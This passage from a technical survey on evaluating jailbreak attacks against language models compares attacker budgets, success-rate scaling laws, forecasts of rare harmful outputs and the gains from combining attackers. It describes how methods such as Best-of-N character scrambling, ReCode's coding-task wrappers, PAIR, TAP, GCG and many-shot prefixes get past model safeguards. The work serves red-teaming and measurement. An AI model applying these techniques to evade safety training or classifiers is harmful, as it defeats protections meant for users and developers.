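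Anthropic now also tests new classifiers with a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that has worked before. This shortens a test from about a day to three hours and ranks the classifiers in the same order as the longer test. The library could become outdated too. If engineers keep adjusting the classifiers until these 79 sessions fail, they will need sessions with new strategies to find out whether the classifiers have become harder to beat or only block the old strategies.

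## Cost, budget and the gain from combining attackers

Anthropic compared Anvil with people by counting requests, a measure that leaves out computing power and working time. Comparisons between other kinds of attacker have the same problem.

### What each attacker spends

Gradient search runs forward passes through the target to compute outputs and backward passes to compute gradients. Language-model search calls the target, the attacker model and usually a judge. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning uses most of its budget during training, before the test begins. Human red-teaming takes hours of work, which organisers pay for in wages or prizes.

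The table includes Best-of-N, a simple attack from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), and figures for TAP from *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Dashes mark missing values.

| Attacker | Source | Calls to the target | Other effort | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N on GPT-4o | Hughes and colleagues | Up to 10,000 per request | Judge calls | $866 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) | Zou and colleagues | 256,000 forward and 500 backward passes per search | – | – |
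| PAIR | Chao and colleagues | Up to 90 per request | One attacker reply per call | – |
| TAP on GPT-5 | He and colleagues | Up to 20 per request | 45 attacker calls per request | – |
| RL-Hammer | *Heads of Security* | About 99,000 in training | – | – |
| Slingshot | Nellessen and Kachman | – | 156 GPU-hours of training | – |
| Contest on agents | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 1.8 million in total | One month, almost 2,000 people | $171,800 in prizes |
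| Constitutional Classifiers bounty | Sharma and colleagues | – | 4,720 hours | Up to $15,000 per report |

The contest's prizes come to about ten cents per attempt, which is cheap only because most competitors won nothing. A criminal who had to hire them would pay far more.

An attacker is trained once, so the number of training attacks per request falls as it is used on more requests. RL-Hammer used 99,000 attacks in training. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP sent an average of 22.5 prompts per request. Even if RL-Hammer's trained attacker always succeeded with its first prompt, it would save 21.5 prompts per request, so it would take about 4,600 requests to make up for the training attacks.

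### Why the ranking depends on the unit

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure cost in arithmetic operations. For a model with P parameters and a text of L tokens, a forward pass takes about

operations ≈ 2 · P · L

On a model with 7 billion parameters, a full GCG search with 100 tokens per evaluation takes about 3.6 × 10^17 operations. Ten thousand Best-of-N attempts with answers of 250 tokens take about a tenth of that, but each answer also has to be judged. If a judge with 8 billion parameters reads 2,000 tokens per answer, judging adds 3.2 × 10^17 operations, and the two attacks then take about the same number of operations.

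Judging can also account for most of the dollar cost. It made up 95% of what Hughes and colleagues spent on cheap targets such as GPT-4o Mini.

He et al. instead limit calls to the target, because a company can count and restrict them and close the account. By that measure, the best of their eleven attacks was ReNeLLM, which has a language model reword a request and embed it in an innocent-looking task. It succeeded on 98.7% of requests across five targets, after an average of 3.9 calls. But it often rewrote a prompt several times before sending it, so it looks much less efficient to someone who pays for the attacker model. No attack driven by a language model was the most efficient in calls to both the target and the attacker model.

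### Two comparisons of computing cost

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared five attacks on ten open models and recorded the operations each one used. Every attack had to pass the same filter, which rejects text with very unusual pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the researchers adapted each attack to it. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search succeeded on an average of 82% of requests, GCG on 24% and PAIR on 13%. Random search also succeeded most often for a given amount of computation.

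Ehghaghi and colleagues found nearly the opposite order. They compared GCG and PAIR with an attacker that picks at random from eight fixed disguises, such as role-play and encodings. The table shows how many trillions of operations each attack needed to break half of the requests, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Fixed disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
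| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | Never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen 3 4B with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the ranking by Ehghaghi and colleagues applies to very small compute budgets. They gave GCG at most ten steps of 128 candidates, about 0.5% of the original search. By their formula, one step on Qwen 2.5 7B takes roughly 200 trillion operations, so GCG passed the 50% mark after two or three steps, when it had changed only a few tokens. Their totals also seem to leave out most of the judging, since one reading by their judge would take about 32 trillion operations, more than several of the totals for fixed disguises.

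Neither study counts human work. The random search of Boreiko and colleagues starts from a long template that people wrote, and people also devised the eight disguises. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four kinds of attack by the compute they use and also finds prompt-based attacks more efficient than optimisation. Comparing compute helps someone choose among existing attacks, but it leaves out the human work of inventing them.

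### Best-of-N as a baseline

Best-of-N shuffles letters within the words of a request, capitalizes some, alters a few characters and sends the result. If the target refuses, Best-of-N makes another random variation of the request, without using the reply to guide the changes. If a more elaborate attacker can't beat Best-of-N at the same cost, its added complexity hasn't helped.

Hughes and colleagues tested Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request, on 159 requests and read every flagged answer by hand. With 10,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% to GPT-4o. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 altered copies succeeded on 24% of requests, about 3.5 times as many as 500 unaltered copies.

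Whether an attack beats Best-of-N can depend on the budget. In tests by He and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. They also tested three newer models with 20 calls for each of 100 requests. Their own attack, ReCode, rewords a request once, scrambles some characters and wraps the result in a coding task.

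| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

All three more elaborate attacks beat the baseline here, but 20 calls is a small budget for a method that relies on repetition. In the tests by He and colleagues, the targets also picked their most likely token every time, which removes some of the randomness that Best-of-N exploits. When Hughes and colleagues set their targets to do the same, success rates on text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 points.

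Repetition helps only if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) proposes checking this by dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. A value near 1 means the attempts were different. A fixed prompt sent many times to a target without randomness would score close to zero, because every attempt would return the same answer.

### How success grows with the budget

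If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. The average over many requests shrinks much more slowly, because the easy requests break first and leave the hard ones. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly follows a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

Here ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, and a and b are constants for each target. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor.

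On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 41.19% at N = 100 and 62.70% at N = 1,000. The negative natural logarithms are 0.887 and 0.467, so the factor is 0.467 / 0.887 = 0.526, which gives b = 0.28. For N = 10,000, we multiply again and get 0.467 × 0.526 = 0.246. The predicted success rate is e^(−0.246), or 78.2%, and Hughes and colleagues measured 77.99%. The same calculation works for their other targets:

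| Target | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000, predicted | N = 10,000, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.2% | 78.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 50.8% | 49.7% |

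This is easier than a real forecast, because the rates at small N are averages over reshuffled versions of the full run. When Hughes and colleagues forecast from 1,000 attempts, their predictions for text were off by an average of 4.4 points, and they tended to underestimate success on the most vulnerable models.

Longer extrapolations are much riskier. By the same formula, reaching 95% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take about 2.8 million attempts per request, nearly 300 times the largest budget anyone tested, and cost about $370,000. The formula also can't be used to determine whether every request eventually breaks, because its predicted rate approaches 100% for any positive b. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits its own results with a saturating curve, which can level off below 100%.

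Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In experiments on small open models, the exponent drifted upwards as N grew, so a fixed exponent would predict too little success at large budgets. Biroli's alternative formula, with five constants per model, predicted results at 10,000 attempts from data on at most 100. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that an injected adversarial prompt can change the growth in success rate from slow to exponential. Biroli suggests that such a change may come from the limited number of test requests. Once only the hardest request remains, the failure rate must fall exponentially, at that request's own rate.

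Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how p varies between requests and use this to forecast the success rate for larger numbers of attempts. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They warn that testers have to fit the curve again if the attacker, target, judge or set of requests changes.

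A Best-of-N success rate is also weak evidence of how reliably any single prompt works. When Hughes and colleagues retried text prompts that had worked once, the prompts worked again about 30% of the time on average, from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Forecasts of rare failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict them from inputs that have not yet caused them. For each input x, they estimate s(x), the probability that the input produces the harmful behaviour, instead of sampling one answer. In most tests, they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, calculated from the model's output probabilities.

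They then look only at the most dangerous inputs. Let s_n be the level that one input in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n inputs. Their forecast assumes that

−log(s_n) = c · n^(−k)

This has the same form as the Best-of-N curve, but describes the worst single input instead of the share of requests broken. Suppose one input in 100 has at least a 10^−6 probability of success and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. Testing ten times as many inputs then multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. Two more tenfold increases bring it to −2.67 and then −1.78, so the worst of 100,000 inputs should have a success probability of about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. An attacker who sent that input 100 times would succeed at least once about 81% of the time, although a test of 1,000 inputs with one answer each would probably have found nothing.

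Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten most dangerous, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. However, when a forecast uses only ten values, a few unusual queries in the sample can shift it.

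The method assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, and Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt. Even a perfect forecast would therefore give only the highest s(x) among one attacker's likely inputs, which is a lower bound on V. No one could have predicted from a curve fitted to PISmith's failures on GPT-5.6-Luna that an attacker trained on a series of targets would break that model in most cases.

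### Combining attackers

If attackers A and B find inputs x_A and x_B for the same request, both inputs belong to the allowed set X, so

V ≥ max(s(x_A), s(x_B))

For each request, the maximum of two attackers' values is at least as large as either value. The same holds for the averages over all requests, so adding a weak attacker can't loosen the bound.

Suppose a test has ten forbidden behaviours. Attacker A breaks numbers 1 to 4 and attacker B breaks numbers 3 to 7. Both break 3 and 4, so together they break seven. B alone gives a lower bound of 50%, and the combination gives 70%. With the same individual scores, the combined total could have ranged from five, if B had broken everything A did, to nine, if no behaviour had been broken by both.

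Chance would also give a total of seven. If A breaks 40% of behaviours and B an unrelated 50%, they should share two out of ten, so the gain doesn't show that the attackers have complementary skills. The combination also uses both attackers' budgets, so the fair comparison is with B on a doubled budget. The combined total also includes both attackers' false successes. If the judge was wrong about behaviours 1 and 7, the true total is five, so a tester should first recheck the behaviours that only one attacker broke.

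AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers, takes the worst case in this way. It runs two versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes, a third attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs no gradient. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein combine these attacks for two reasons. First, some classifiers defeat one attack almost completely, but in their tests at least one other always worked well. Second, attacks with similar success rates often fool the classifier on different images. By 2022, the RobustBench ranking had AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

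Attacks on language models also overlap only partly. In the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, the six automated attacks on DERTA together succeeded on nearly twice as many requests as the best one alone. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) ran eleven attacks on models that accept images and text. Against guarded models, the best single attack reached 53% to 73% of the combined total, and between four and six of the eleven succeeded where no other did. The average over the attacks understated the combined result by a factor of 3.3 without a defence and up to 6.8 with the strongest defence, so an average can make a defence look better than it is.

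Even different settings of one attack can break different requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) ran PAIR on Mistral 7B with each of its three standard approaches. Within three rounds, the best approach broke 69% of requests and all three together broke 88%. But much of this gain may come from making three times as many attempts. After one round, the approaches had broken 19%, 17% and 24% of requests separately and 48% together, close to the roughly 49% expected if their successes were unrelated. Maple and colleagues didn't test whether running the best approach three times would do as well.

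Their other attack, which teaches the model a secret code, shows how judging errors can build up when settings are combined. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best of 36 settings broke 17% of requests, and all 36 together broke 43%. If a judge wrongly flagged 1.5% of answers and its errors were independent, the combined rate across 36 settings would be about 42% even for a model that never misbehaved. Gao measured a false-positive rate of about 16% for the judge used with this attack, though on a different set of answers, so the 43% needs checking by hand.

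Attackers can also combine their methods within one prompt. Hughes and colleagues placed a long series of examples of harmful compliance before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests, so pooling its successes with those of Best-of-N could have raised the success rate by at most 6.3 percentage points. Using both in the same prompt raised it by about 20 points and reduced the number of attempts needed to reach 74% from about 6,000 to 274. Running attackers separately and pooling their results can miss gains like this.

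### What to report with a lower bound

A tester should first state what access the attacker had, including whether it knew the defence and saw any filter scores. The budget should cover calls to the target, attacker and judge models, as well as training and paid hours, including those used in failed runs. Reporting the success rate at several budgets helps, since rankings can reverse between budgets and a curve that is still rising shows that the search stopped too early. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist for image models that similarly recommends using adaptive and varied attacks and verifying that each has converged.

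Readers need to know the number of attempts per request, reported separately, and whether one success was enough to count a request as broken. They also need the judge's error rates on this target's answers and the results of resending the successful prompts. Publishing which requests each attacker broke lets others combine the results with their own.

Finally, the tester should say whether the developer had trained the target against this attacker or a similar one. In the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, extra safety training that used attacks in ordinary language reduced PAIR's success rate on Qwen 3 4B from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. A tester who used only PAIR would have reported that the model had become safer.

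A usable statement, here for an invented test, might read: "The attacker knew the defence but saw only text. It broke 31 of 100 requests, using up to 200 calls to the target and 400 to the attacker model for each. People read all 31 answers and confirmed 28. We sent each of those 28 prompts 50 more times, and 19 worked at least ten times. The developer had not trained the target on attacks from this program." A reader can tell from this that at least 28 requests have a working jailbreak and that 19 of the prompts work repeatedly. The test doesn't show whether an attacker with a larger budget or a different idea could break the other 72 requests.
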